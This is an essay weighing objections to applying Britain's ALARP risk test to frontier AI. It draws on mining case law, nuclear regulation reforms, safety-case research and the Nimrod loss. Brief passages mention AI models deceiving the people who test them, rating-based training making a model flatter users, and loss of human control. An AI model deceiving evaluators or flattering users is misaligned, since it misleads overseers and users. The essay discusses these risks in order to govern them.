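# Does the ALARP Test Fit AI? Objections and Defences

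## What the ALARP test asks and how it came to be proposed for AI

ALARP, short for "as low as reasonably practicable", is the British legal standard for how far a company must go to protect people from the risks it creates. The company must keep adding precautions until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. The standard comes from coal mining and now covers factories, building sites, oil platforms and nuclear power stations. Since 2024 a few researchers have discussed it for frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models about as capable as the most advanced ones. They worry about harms such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and loss of human control over a system. Whether the test suits this technology is disputed.

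### The mine roadway

Joseph Edwards, a timberman at Marine Colliery in south Wales, was walking along an underground roadway when a mass of material fell from its side and killed him. The wall was very hard fireclay, and the mine had put up no timber or lining to hold it. It failed along a "glassy slant", a smooth, slippery surface that does not bind to the rock beside it. Here the surface was a fossilised tree.

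Under the Coal Mines Act 1911, the owner had to make the roof and sides of every travelling road secure. Its only defence to a civil claim was to prove that avoiding the breach had not been reasonably practicable. The National Coal Board, the state body that ran the mines, tried to prove this. The wall had looked strong, with no sign of a hidden flaw. The Board's lawyers argued that if it had to prop this road, it would have to prop every road in every mine, which would be far too expensive.

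The National Coal Board lost *Edwards v National Coal Board* in the Court of Appeal in 1949. It was being asked to prop only the underground roads that needed it, and it had never worked out which those were. Lord Justice Asquith described the assessment it had failed to make as a computation, in which the owner weighs the "quantum of risk" against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The owner is excused only if the two are grossly disproportionate, with the risk insignificant beside the sacrifice.

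Asquith also held that "reasonably practicable" is a narrower term than "physically possible", so an owner need not do everything that could be done. He required the owner to make the computation before the accident, which excludes hindsight. Lord Justice Tucker added that the greater the risk, "the less will be the weight to be given to the factor of cost".

### The 1974 Act and the burden of proof

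Parliament built the same idea into the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, which followed the report of Lord Robens's committee and still governs British workplaces. Section 2 requires every employer to ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, the health, safety and welfare of its employees at work. Section 3 requires an employer to run its business so that, so far as is reasonably practicable, it does not expose people it does not employ to risks to their health or safety. Section 3 is more relevant to AI, since few of the people a model might harm work for its developer.

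The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) is the regulator that enforces the Act. According to its guidance to inspectors, a 1993 ruling in a case against the trustees of the Science Museum held that "risk" in section 3 means the possibility of danger, so a prosecutor need not show that anyone was in actual danger.

Under Section 40, when a case depends on what was reasonably practicable, the accused duty-holder (the person or company that must reduce the risk) has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more than it did. It must therefore explain why it left a precaution out. In most criminal trials, by contrast, the prosecution must prove every part of the offence.

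The Act's phrase "so far as is reasonably practicable" is abbreviated SFAIRP. HSE treats SFAIRP and ALARP as one test, though some engineers, mainly in Australia, do not. The European Commission challenged the qualification in court because the EU's framework directive on safety at work states the employer's duty in absolute terms. The European Court of Justice dismissed the case in June 2007.

### The rule as a formula

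Asquith's two scales translate into a short inequality. Take the precaution unless

*C* > *D* × (*R*₀ − *R*₁)

- *C* is the sacrifice that the precaution demands of the duty-holder in money, time and trouble. HSE counts installation, running costs, maintenance, lost output and any temporary shutdown, and subtracts whatever the duty-holder gains from the measure. The duty-holder's ability to pay does not count, so a poor company gets no discount.
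- *R*₀ is the expected harm as things stand: the probability of each harmful event multiplied by its severity, added up over all the events.
- *R*₁ is the expected harm with the precaution in place. It includes any harm from the same hazard that the precaution moves on to someone else, as when a fan clears fumes from a workshop by blowing them into the street.
- *D* is the disproportion factor. It is always greater than one, and HSE believes that it should rise as the initial risk rises.

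If *D* were one, this would be ordinary cost-benefit analysis, in which a measure's benefits must at least equal its cost. Because *D* is larger, a duty-holder may have to take a precaution that costs more than the value of the harm it prevents. HSE calls *D* a "proportion factor" and has published no algorithm for finding it. It knows of no authoritative ruling on whether the factor should grow with the risk, and it tells inspectors to argue the point in light of all the circumstances.

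HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for new staff, gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to save five workers from bruised knees is obviously grossly disproportionate, while spending the same sum to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is obviously proportionate. Both examples are easy because they leave out probability. HSE concedes that many real decisions weigh a continuing cost against the remote chance of a single event, and that these require judgement.

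Some of HSE's working rules affect the result as much as the formula does. A duty-holder with several affordable options must choose the one that leaves the least risk, even if another is much cheaper. The comparison normally starts from the present situation or, for something not yet built, from an option already known to be reasonably practicable. HSE also gives extra weight to accidents that kill many people at once because, in its view, society minds one accident with ten deaths more than ten accidents with one death each. HSE tells its staff that harm will sometimes occur even when a duty-holder has done everything the law requires.

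### Three bands, and good practice

HSE's Tolerability of Risk framework, first set out for nuclear power stations in 1988, adds upper and lower limits that the ALARP formula lacks. It is usually drawn as a carrot or an upside-down triangle, divided into three bands. In the top band, the risk is unacceptable whatever its benefits. In the bottom band, it is broadly acceptable, and HSE will not usually press for further reductions. In the middle band, people may run the risk for the sake of its benefits, provided that it is ALARP. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites the British nuclear regulator's limits for a member of the public: a risk of death is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

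In law, the ALARP duty applies at every level of risk. A cheap and effective precaution is compulsory even where the risk is small, and a risk in the middle band is ALARP only when the duty-holder has taken every precaution that passes the test. The diagram misleads many readers because it suggests that the duty applies only in the middle band and that any risk there is already ALARP. This matters for AI because AI researchers have mostly met ALARP through the diagram.

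In practice, few duty-holders calculate risks and costs. HSE thinks it probably makes most of its judgements by comparing what a company does with "relevant good practice". It defines good practice as the methods of risk control that it has "judged and recognised as satisfying the law" when a duty-holder applies them appropriately to a relevant case. These standards appear in approved codes of practice and official guidance, and HSE settles them in discussion with employers, trade unions, suppliers and other departments. A company that follows them need not work out the risks and costs itself, because those who wrote the standards have already done so. A company that uses another method must show that the method controls the risk at least as well.

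HSE, rather than industry, decides what counts as good practice. A practice that every firm follows may still fall short of ALARP, and a strict measure that a few firms have adopted voluntarily does not bind the rest until HSE has evaluated and recognised it.

A new technology may have no relevant good practice. The duty-holder then follows whatever existing practice applies, asks what more it could do, and takes those further measures unless a comparison "from first principles" rules them out. Professional judgement is often enough for that comparison. Where the hazards are high and the answer is unclear, HSE expects a formal cost-benefit analysis that converts risk and sacrifice into money, and treats the result as one consideration among several.

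### How the test reached AI

Before the ALARP test was proposed for AI, researchers borrowed a related tool, the safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The British nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes four components of a safety case for an AI model: objectives that the system must meet to be safe enough, arguments that it meets them, evidence for the arguments, and the scope within which they hold. The UK's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research agenda the same year, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have written them into their safety policies.

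Borrowing the safety case leaves the first of those components open, because "safe enough" needs a standard. In Britain, HSE can reject a safety case if the design does not reduce risks to ALARP levels. Frontier developers face no such rule. Most use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, in biology or hacking for example, that trigger extra safeguards when a model reaches them.

Koessler and colleagues, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed that companies set risk thresholds, which are limits on the likelihood and severity of harm, and use them to decide where to set capability thresholds. Because estimates of AI risk are so unreliable, they advised companies to rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. They described ALARP as an option used in other industries, but did not recommend it. A regulator can set two risk thresholds and require risk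 between them to be ALARP. The cost of safeguards then affects what a company must do below the upper threshold, but not which risks are unacceptable. They recorded complaints that the principle is vague, leads to harmful risk aversion and stifles innovation, and noted that another criterion could apply between the two thresholds.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), a survey led from Oxford, is similar in that respect. It lists ALARP among the established techniques for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, and contrasts it with the capability thresholds that frontier developers use. Ziosi and colleagues argue that those thresholds capture the possibility of harm but often neglect the circumstances that make it likely. Safeguards are then harder to justify and calibrate, because they aren't tied to a concrete accident. The survey treats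 how to tie the criteria for frontier AI to harms as an open problem. By design it proposes no solutions, including ALARP.

The warmest support comes from the University of York, which has long researched safety cases. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) start from the usual definition of risk as probability combined with severity. If a model has even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity appears to be infinite, and an ordinary risk assessment can no longer make useful comparisons. They argue that ALARP eases this difficulty because the question becomes whether further risk reduction is worth its cost. A risk owner who finds the cost of reducing the risk further grossly disproportionate to the improvement may choose to deploy.

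That is a real attraction of the test, but the argument overlooks a problem. If the severity is infinite, *R*₀ − *R*₁ is infinite for every precaution that lowers the probability at all. No cost is then grossly disproportionate, so the developer must take every such precaution, including never deploying the model. ALARP helps only if the severity is finite, however enormous, or if the duty-holder relies on judgement instead of multiplying probability by severity.

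In the same paper, the York researchers use the example of a model that may give dangerous help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons because its training data contain the relevant science and are too vast to clean completely. The developer therefore trains the model on human ratings of its answers. Because that method is imperfect, the developer adds deliberative alignment, a technique in which the model reasons about safety rules before it replies. The risk owner then accepts that training on ratings has made the model more likely to flatter users. The example shows how risk is reduced in steps and who answers for the remainder. It includes no costs, though, so it never reaches the point where a developer would have to show that one more safeguard was grossly disproportionate.

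Work on ALARP for machine learning in general is older and broader than the frontier proposal, and does not amount to support for it. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025) concerns engineers who bring a complex model, such as a neural network, into safety-critical work. The duty-holder is the engineering firm, which already owes the duty and knows what it will use the model for. The paper also defines ALARP by whether further reduction is "disproportionate", omitting the "gross" on which the British test depends.

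### Whether any law applies it to frontier developers

No statute now in force appears to apply ALARP specifically to frontier AI developers. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff, summarises what Californian and EU law require of these companies: incident reporting, standards for model evaluation, risk management practices and whistleblower protection. California, New York and Illinois have all passed frontier AI laws, but *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, published in mid-2026 by the American advocacy group ARI, complains that no existing law requires developers to have safety practices that adequately address the risks. ARI is campaigning for such a law and so has reason to stress the gap, but nothing in Kodama and Chen's summary contradicts its claim.

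The EU's AI Act comes closest in wording. Its provisions on the most powerful general-purpose models call for risk management "proportionate to the risks", but that phrase lacks the bias towards safety that gross disproportion provides. For separate high-risk systems, such as those that affect access to education or jobs, the Commission's first draft required developers to reduce risks "as far as possible". Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, examined the effect of the same words in medical device regulation, where the Commission had refused to let manufacturers read them as ALARP and had excluded economic considerations. The bodies that certify devices no longer knew when risk reduction could stop, and some consultants advised their clients to keep the cost analysis in a separate document. Fraser and Bello y Villarino concluded that an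 open test of reasonableness would be more honest. This is an argument for something like ALARP, though they were not writing about frontier models.

In Britain, where the test originated, Ritchie's *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* was still urging a future government to deliver the regulation of AI models promised earlier. The 1974 Act has no list of industries, so section 3 already binds an AI company that runs a business in Britain. No court seems to have decided whether section 3 covers harm from a model that people outside the company query from home or run on their own machines.

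Critics say the test is too vague to give a single answer and tends to approve what the developer has already chosen. They add that nobody can list AI's hazards in advance, that the test assumes a settled design, and that attackers, unlike physical hazards, adapt to safeguards. Defenders reply that ALARP is a test of precautions, so it can be applied even when nobody can measure the level of risk. They also point out that HSE already has a rule for scientific uncertainty, and that a flexible duty suits a technology whose methods keep changing.

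## The objection that the test is too vague to give one answer

Two honest engineers can apply ALARP to the same safeguard and disagree about whether the law requires it. Safety specialists complained about this long before anyone suggested the test for AI. Some think the vagueness lets companies do too little, while others, especially in nuclear power, think it makes companies spend far too much. Both complaints concern the phrase "reasonably practicable", which Parliament did not define in the 1974 Act.

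### What the words leave open

Economists and safety regulators interpret the test differently. In *ALARP*, Jones-Lee and Aven (2011) try to resolve the apparent conflict between ordinary cost-benefit analysis and the margin of gross disproportion that HSE and some other regulators require. Suppose a measure costs £5 million and prevents harm worth £1 million. An economist would reject it. Under gross disproportion, the company must adopt it if the factor is ten but may reject it if the factor is three, and HSE has published no method for choosing between the two.

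There is a case for each reading. The extra £4 million might prevent more harm if spent elsewhere. But the company creates the risk and other people bear it, so a margin protects them when the company has underestimated the danger.

A more careful procedure does not remove the difficulty. In *ALARP Explored*, Redmill (2010) separates the preparation that the principle requires from its central purpose, which is to decide whether a risk is tolerable. A company that prepares well still has to make that decision, and Redmill begins his report with how differently people perceive risk.

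Melchers (2001), in *On the ALARP approach to risk management*, objected that in practice people negotiate the criteria for ALARP decisions and the public cannot scrutinise the result. This objection is about accountability as much as vagueness, because outsiders could at least compare decisions if regulators applied a vague standard in the open. The problem would be worse for frontier AI, since most of the people exposed to the risk are outside the company, the company knows best what its safeguards cost, and no regulator yet has the job of challenging its ALARP judgements.

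### One hazard at a time, or all together

People who agree on the size of the margin can still get different answers by dividing the system up differently. Menon, Bloomfield and Clement, in *Interpreting ALARP* (2013), examined real safety arguments from several industries. They found that engineers commonly claimed a system's risk was ALARP because the risk from each hazard, taken alone, was ALARP, usually without justifying that step.

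Menon and colleagues list situations in which the ALARP test fails. The engineers may have missed a hazard. A safeguard against one hazard may worsen another. For example, a fire safety measure on a submarine may raise the risk of drowning. Several safeguards may also rely on the same limited resource, such as an operator's attention, which runs out when several hazards occur at once.

Assessors can also get the wrong answer when one cost serves several purposes. Suppose a system for monitoring an AI model's use costs £30 million a year and prevents harm worth £1 million a year in each of four areas, biological weapons, hacking, fraud and sabotage. With a disproportion factor of 10, the company must spend up to £10 million a year on each area, so an engineer who assesses the areas separately would reject the system in all four. But the combined benefit is £4 million a year, which raises the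 limit to £40 million, so the company must install the system. Frontier developers could easily make this mistake because they usually set capability thresholds separately for each area.

Dividing a system between organisations can have the same effect. In a military example from the same paper, one team is responsible for training and another for operations. Realistic training is more dangerous for the trainees but makes operations safer. If the training team has to show only that its own risk is ALARP, it has a reason to make training less realistic, for instance by holding it only in daylight, and the total risk may rise. An AI developer and a company that deploys its model would be in a similar position if each had to justify its own part without seeing the other's risks.

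Menon and colleagues also put the test into mathematical form. Rearranged slightly, their condition is that design A fails the test if some other design B has a lower risk and either costs less or satisfies

(*R*(A) − *R*(B)) / (*C*(B) − *C*(A)) > *f*

Here *R* is a design's risk, *C* is its cost, and *f* is the smallest reduction in risk per extra pound that still obliges the company to pay. If risk is measured in pounds, *f* is one divided by the disproportion factor.

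Several designs can meet this condition, and they may spread the risk differently. One might give every group of people a moderate reduction in risk, which Menon and colleagues call fairness in improvement. Another might mainly reduce the risk to the group in most danger, which they call fairness in outcome. Official guidance offers little help with the choice. This is a less serious problem for ALARP than the others, because the law sets a minimum, and more than one design can meet it.

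### A safeguard that costs £20 million

The largest disagreements are likely to be about probability. For example, a safeguard might cost £20 million a year and cut by a tenth the yearly chance of an accident that would kill 10,000 people. Suppose each death prevented is valued at £2 million and the disproportion factor is 10.

The accident would cause £20 billion of harm. If its yearly chance is *p*, the safeguard prevents harm worth *p* × £2 billion in an average year. The company must spend up to ten times that amount, which is *p* × £20 billion.

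| Yearly chance of the accident | Average harm prevented per year | Limit on required spending | Must the company pay £20 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | £2,000 | £20,000 | No |
| 1 in 10,000 | £200,000 | £2 million | No |
| 1 in 1,000 | £2 million | £20 million | Only just |
| 1 in 100 | £20 million | £200 million | Yes |

The test's answer changes at a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000. The size of the disproportion factor matters much less. Cutting it from 10 to 2 moves the crossover only to 1 in 200. Safeguards costing £20,000 or less are compulsory on every row of the table, but that sum would not pay for one engineer, so the verdict on most serious safeguards depends on the probability.

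Experts' estimates of the risk from AI differ by more than the whole range in the table. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, that year put the chance of AI causing human extinction within thirty years at 10 to 20 per cent. Spread evenly over those years, that is a yearly chance of between 1 in 300 and 1 in 150. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has called extinction by AI less likely than extinction by asteroid, and an impact on that scale comes about once in 100 million years, which puts the two views more than 100,000 times apart.

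Both men were talking about extinction, and neither was presenting a calculation. Their estimates for an accident that kills 10,000 people might well be closer together, but the verdict on the safeguard would still differ if one estimate were above 1 in 1,000 and the other below it. The safeguard's effect is also uncertain, because there is no record of AI catastrophes from which to learn whether it cuts the risk by a tenth or by a hundredth.

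A single expert can also reach several answers. Suppose she puts a 95 per cent probability on a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 and 5 per cent on a yearly chance of 1 in 100. Her most likely figure gives a limit of £200,000, her average about £10 million, and her worst case £200 million. Only the worst case makes the safeguard compulsory. Menon and colleagues found no consensus on whether ALARP calls for the worst case or the expected risk.

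They also point out that a company can spend money on studying a risk instead of reducing it. The research may lower the estimate without lowering the risk. In this example, a study that lowered the accepted figure from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 would mean the company no longer had to spend £20 million. That is proper if the study is right, but the saving gives the company a strong interest in the result.

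HSE expects a more rigorous argument from the duty-holder where the initial risk is greater. This is sensible when both sides roughly agree on the size of the risk. But a developer who believes catastrophe is almost impossible will think a short argument is enough, and an inspector who disagrees will have to settle the disputed probability before deciding how much rigour to ask for.

### The complaint that it demands too much

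In Britain's nuclear industry, the complaint is the opposite. The *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), by the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce under John Fingleton, concluded that ALARP sometimes works as a "ratchet" that forces risks ever lower for negligible benefit. Companies and regulators had come to focus on "as low as" and neglect "reasonably practicable". The taskforce's interim report earlier that year had linked doubts about the meaning of "reasonably practicable" to risk aversion, delay and cost.

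Its main example is a radiation dose. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which regulates nuclear safety in Britain, sets a benchmark dose below which its inspectors need not look for further improvements. The benchmark for people living outside a nuclear site is 0.02 millisieverts a year. The figure combines HSE's "broadly acceptable" risk of death, one in a million per year, with the standard assumption that radiation causes a 5 per cent risk of fatal cancer per sievert. The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 millisieverts a year, nearly all of it from natural sources and medical procedures. A transatlantic flight adds about 0.08.

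Supporters of the benchmark say it only guides inspectors on when to stop. The Taskforce found that companies and inspectors treat it as a target anyway. HSE, which regulated nuclear safety before ONR, also lowered the dose benchmarks in 2006 because typical doses in the industry had fallen. ONR acknowledges that estimates of the risk had hardly changed.

The Taskforce's case studies come from the approval of Hitachi's Advanced Boiling Water Reactor. The design put the spent fuel pool on the operating deck, as is usual for such reactors. Some inspectors objected, citing a 30-centimetre limit on lifting fuel at Sizewell B, a reactor of a fundamentally different design. One alternative involved a ramp that needed a 230-metre structure. ONR accepted the original design after a long and expensive dispute. Hitachi also added expensive air filters, which reduced emissions by one ten-thousandth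 of the legal dose limit.

Companies often give in to such demands because they expect compliance to cost less than arguing. The Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes Britain's nuclear warheads, argued over earthquake protection for a new building and saved about £94 million and nine months. That supports Melchers's point about negotiation, since the cost of meeting the standard depended partly on how hard the company argued. However, the Taskforce chose these cases to argue for reform, and they do not show how common such excesses are.

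The nuclear complaint probably differs from the usual worry about AI more because of the industries' circumstances than because of the test's wording. ONR can shut a plant down, and the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce describes much of the nuclear industry as close to a monopoly, with weak incentives to cut costs or challenge the regulator. Frontier AI developers compete with each other and have no ALARP regulator to satisfy. The same vague standard that leads a nuclear operator to buy unnecessary filters would more likely lead AI developers to do too little.

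### The British and American reforms

The Taskforce wanted the government, instead of regulators, to define tolerable risk for nuclear power. Ministers would direct ONR to treat any risk at or below the broadly acceptable level as ALARP unless there were strong reasons not to.

The Taskforce also wanted to abolish gross disproportion. The law firm Burges Salmon's *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk* explains that new legislation would require whatever is proportionate after "a multi-faceted consideration of the level of risk". The proposal would put into law a judge's remark in *Baker v Quantum Clothing*, a case under the older Factories Act 1961, that gross disproportion is an "unjustified gloss" on the statutory wording.

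This change would weaken the test without making it much clearer. If "proportionate" means a factor of one, the company in the £20 million example could omit the safeguard at risks of up to 1 in 100, rather than 1 in 1,000. The experts would still disagree about whether the risk was above that level. But "multi-faceted consideration" may not mean a factor of one, and inspectors and companies would then have a new vague term to interpret.

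The UK government responded on 13 March 2026 and supported all 47 of the Taskforce's recommendations. It promised an expert panel on tolerable risk, which would report by June 2026. The panel would compare ONR's approach with those of foreign nuclear regulators and other dangerous industries, and consider the proposed direction to ONR. Its remit did not include HSE's numerical boundaries for other industries.

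The government was more cautious about gross disproportion. It promised to clarify proportionality through secondary legislation, "having regard to" the Taskforce's suggestions, after consulting industry and trade unions in the summer of 2026. Any option would have to keep the existing level of protection. The law firm Reed Smith's *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation* describes this as a plan to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation, which sounds as if the government would keep the margin and explain it. UK Parliament's *Government Response to the Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2026), a ministerial statement, limits the clarification to nuclear power. The government aims to complete the reforms by the end of 2027, subject to parliamentary time.

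*A "Radical Reset" or Regulatory Recalibration?* (2026), from 39 Essex Chambers, asked how far the reforms would change the legal structure of nuclear safety and how much they would weaken regulators' independence. *A radical reset*, from the University of Manchester's Dalton Nuclear Institute, noted that the government had given little detail on how it would carry out the recommendations.

As of October 2026, the deadline for the panel's findings and the summer set aside for consultation have both passed. ONR's revised guidance is due in December. Until then, the industry has the nine principles for applying ALARP that the government published in November 2025. Burges Salmon's *Unlocking the future* describes them. Gross disproportion remains the legal test until legislation or a court changes it.

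The United States may drop its counterpart to ALARP, the requirement to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), even below the legal limits. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has imposed this requirement on the industry for about fifty years, and ONR regards it as broadly equivalent to ALARP. According to Texas Public Radio's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule*, the Commission has proposed to remove it and rely on the existing limits of 5 rem a year for workers and 0.1 rem for the public. (One rem is 10 millisieverts.) Some workers could receive 10 rem in a year with special permission. Public comments closed on 31 August 2026, and the rule could take effect early in 2027.

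Ho Nieh, the Commission's chairman, compared ALARA to a road with a 55-mile-an-hour limit and a second rule to drive as slowly as is reasonably achievable. Drivers would not know whether that meant 50 or 25. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a watchdog group, replied that ALARA, though imperfect, has brought exposures down to very low levels, and that without it companies would lose their incentive to keep them there.

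Nieh's comparison works because drivers can measure their speed. Engineers can measure a radiation dose, and the Commission is keeping its existing model for converting doses into cancer risk, even though scientists dispute the model at low doses. A frontier AI developer has no comparable way to measure the chance that its AI model will help someone build a weapon. A fixed limit on that chance would end the argument about what is reasonable, but the experts in the £20 million example would still disagree about whether an AI model had exceeded it.

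### Whether good practice narrows the range

Defenders of ALARP can fairly reply that hardly anyone has to do the £20 million calculation, because most companies follow relevant good practice instead. HSE guidance (2025) makes that practice the minimum. Two inspectors looking at an unguarded machine will give the same answer because both know the standard for machine guards.

Case law also helps, because *Edwards* requires companies to assess risks before an accident and to lean towards safety. The burden of proof settles some doubtful cases, since the company loses if the evidence leaves it unclear whether a safeguard was reasonably practicable. A developer prosecuted over the £20 million safeguard could not succeed by saying that experts disagree. The burden of proof is the best answer to the charge that a vague test lets companies do as they like, but it depends on somebody bringing a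 case, and for a catastrophic risk the case might come too late.

Good practice and case law do not supply the missing numbers, including the disproportion factor. HSE warns in its guidance that good practice may not exist for some of the hazards it regulates through safety cases, or may be too narrow to satisfy ALARP. It adds that most guidance for onshore industries does not deal adequately with risks to the public, whom a dangerous AI model would mainly threaten. Menon and colleagues make the same point about new technologies and complex systems. Without good practice, the duty-holder has to argue from first principles, which brings back the dispute over probability.

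The nuclear cases are also a reason for some caution about good practice where it does exist. The 30-centimetre limit made sense at Sizewell B but was a poor guide to a different reactor. A precise rule can give the wrong answer, and in a field that changes quickly an inspector may keep enforcing it after the reason for it has gone.

The reply partly succeeds for frontier AI. Protecting a model's files from theft is a form of computer security, where companies have long experience and can borrow recognised methods. They have no comparable experience or methods for stopping a model from deceiving the people who test it. A developer deciding whether to pay for a safeguard against such deception would have to make its own estimate of the risk, and that estimate would largely determine whether it had to pay.

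## The objection that the test approves choices already made

A company can get a convenient answer from ALARP without changing its risk estimate if it applies the test late. Once engineers have fixed a design, ordered equipment and trained staff, almost any serious improvement means undoing finished work, and the cost of undoing it counts as part of the sacrifice. Critics say the test then approves whatever the company had already decided to build. This can happen even when the company follows every step honestly.

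### How a late assessment favours the existing design

Suppose a chemical company is planning a plant that would hold 100 tonnes of a flammable liquid, and that a different process would need only five tonnes. Over the plant's life the smaller stock would prevent harm worth £500,000 on average. With a disproportion factor of 10, the company must switch unless switching costs more than £5 million. (In HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, a note for inspectors of hazardous sites that HSE has since withdrawn, ten is the lowest factor for a risk on the edge of unacceptable.)

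| When the company considers the other process | Cost of switching | Limit on required spending | Must it switch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the concept stage | £2 million | £5 million | Yes |
| After ordering the equipment | £8 million | £5 million | No |
| After building the plant | £40 million | £5 million | No |

The hazard and the benefit are the same in every row of the table. Usually, managers choose the process for commercial reasons and engineers draw up the detailed design before safety specialists list possible improvements, each of which now requires rework. The specialists find each one grossly disproportionate, record their reasons, which may all be accurate, and declare the design ALARP.

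HSE accepts part of this reasoning. According to the same note, a measure that the law requires on a new plant may not be reasonably practicable on an existing one, even if it has become good practice for every new plant. That is fair to an owner who built before anyone had thought of the measure. But it also helps an owner who could have considered the measure at the start and did not, because the ALARP formula does not include the reason a change has become expensive. *Edwards* requires the owner to do the computation before an accident, but that may still be years after the design.

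The order in which a company adopts its safeguards can have a similar effect. Oil & Gas UK's *Guidance on Risk Related Decision Making* (2014), written by a working group from the offshore industry, describes a choice between a cheap, simple measure and a costlier one that reduces the risk further. The costlier measure may be reasonably practicable when judged on its own, but may no longer be once the cheap one is in place.

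Some invented figures show how. Take a site where the expected harm is £10 million over its life. Gas alarms would cost £1 million and prevent £7 million of that harm. Redesigning the process to remove the gas would cost £50 million and prevent £9.5 million. With a factor of 10, the limits on what the company must pay for the redesign are:

- with no alarms: 10 × £9.5 million = £95 million, so the company must redesign;
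- with alarms already fitted: 10 × (£3 million − £0.5 million) = £25 million, so it need not.

A company that fits the alarms first is left with £3 million of expected harm instead of £0.5 million. HSE's answer is to compare every option, including the alarms and the redesign, with the same starting case. This works only if somebody has thought of the redesign before the company buys the alarms.

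The list of options therefore matters as much as the arithmetic, and the company writes most of that list. HSE told its inspectors that the risks were ALARP if neither they nor the operator could identify any further measure that looked reasonable, so the company does not have to justify rejecting an improvement that nobody lists.

Some options get little consideration because they threaten the business itself. *Meaning of duty to ensure safety so far as is reasonably practicable* (2021), from Australia's rail safety regulator, ONRSR, gives the example of an imaginary freight company, ABC Rail, that is worried badly loaded wagons will derail. The company first considers ending the loading work but rejects this as unrealistic because moving freight is its core business. It then compares scales fitted to its existing equipment with a new automated loading system, and buys the automated system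 although it costs more. The test led the company to spend money on safety, but only within the business it had already chosen. An AI developer would probably treat not releasing a model in the same way, though developers did hold back some releases on safety grounds in 2026.

EDF's *Review of possible design modifications to confirm design meets ALARP principle* (2011) is a chapter of the safety report for the reactor that the French company wanted to build in Britain. The chapter examined alternatives, including a different kind of tendon for the inner containment and a higher pressure for one of the emergency pumps. But "confirm" sounds as if the answer came before the analysis, and the title alone can't show whether the engineers considered the alternatives fairly.

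### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006 RAF Nimrod XV230, a maritime patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The government commissioned Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, to investigate the wider causes, and *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) traced them back through decades of decisions. The risk consultancy Risktec summarises the technical findings in *The folly of ‘paper safety’*. The fire began after contact with a hot pipe, and design flaws that engineers introduced in 1969, 1979 and 1989 all played a crucial part. Earlier incidents should have alerted the people responsible.

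The Nimrod already had a safety case, finished about eighteen months before the crash. BAE Systems, the aircraft's manufacturer, and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team drew it up, with the defence technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The work ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to the passages of the review in the London Review of Books' *normalisation of deviance*.

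Haddon-Cave found that the people involved widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and saw the safety case as mostly paperwork. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* notes that he described the work as "archaeological". Staff dug out old design data and other historical documents instead of analysing the aircraft afresh, because their task was to show from the documents that it was safe, not to look for gaps in its safety.

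According to the review's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems had marked 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified" in its own files, so it had fully dealt with at most three in ten.

The organisations signed off the work anyway. Haddon-Cave concluded that BAE Systems gave the ministry's team and QinetiQ the misleading impression at a 2004 handover meeting that it had completed the task, and that it did not disclose how many hazards remained open. QinetiQ supported the sign-off without having read BAE Systems' reports, and the ministry's team accepted the work. In *“Piper 25” Oil & Gas UK Conference*, a speech published by the Judiciary of England and Wales, Haddon-Cave later said that the exercise had produced "a large amount of paper which said that the aircraft was safe".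 He made 84 recommendations, many of them to clarify responsibilities and simplify procedures, and the government accepted almost all of them.

Nimrod is strong evidence that people who start from the belief that a system is safe will overlook what is wrong with it. It is weaker evidence against the ALARP comparison itself, because the safety case missed the key dangers and so nobody got as far as claiming that a remedy for the fire risk would cost too much. Haddon-Cave also blamed the way people did the work, not the method. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes his conclusion that a safety case prepared with proper skill and care would have identified the fire risks and avoided the loss.

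Defenders of safety cases can take some comfort from that passage, but QinetiQ's role is a bigger problem for them. An independent adviser is the usual remedy when a company judges its own work. QinetiQ was the project's independent adviser, and it let the work through.

### Reverse ALARP

Companies can also use the test to argue for taking protection away, which engineers call "reverse ALARP". When a safeguard breaks down or becomes a nuisance, the company argues that the cost of restoring it would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes.

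A short remaining life makes it easier to justify not repairing a plant's safeguards. Suppose a broken safety system would cost £3 million to repair and, once working, would prevent £200,000 worth of harm a year. With a disproportion factor of 10, the owner must spend up to £2 million for every year the plant has left. If the plant has ten years left, the limit is £20 million and the owner must make the repair. If it is due to close in a year, the limit is £2 million and the owner may leave the system broken. An owner who extends its life one year at a time could use this reasoning each year and run the plant for a decade without the safeguard.

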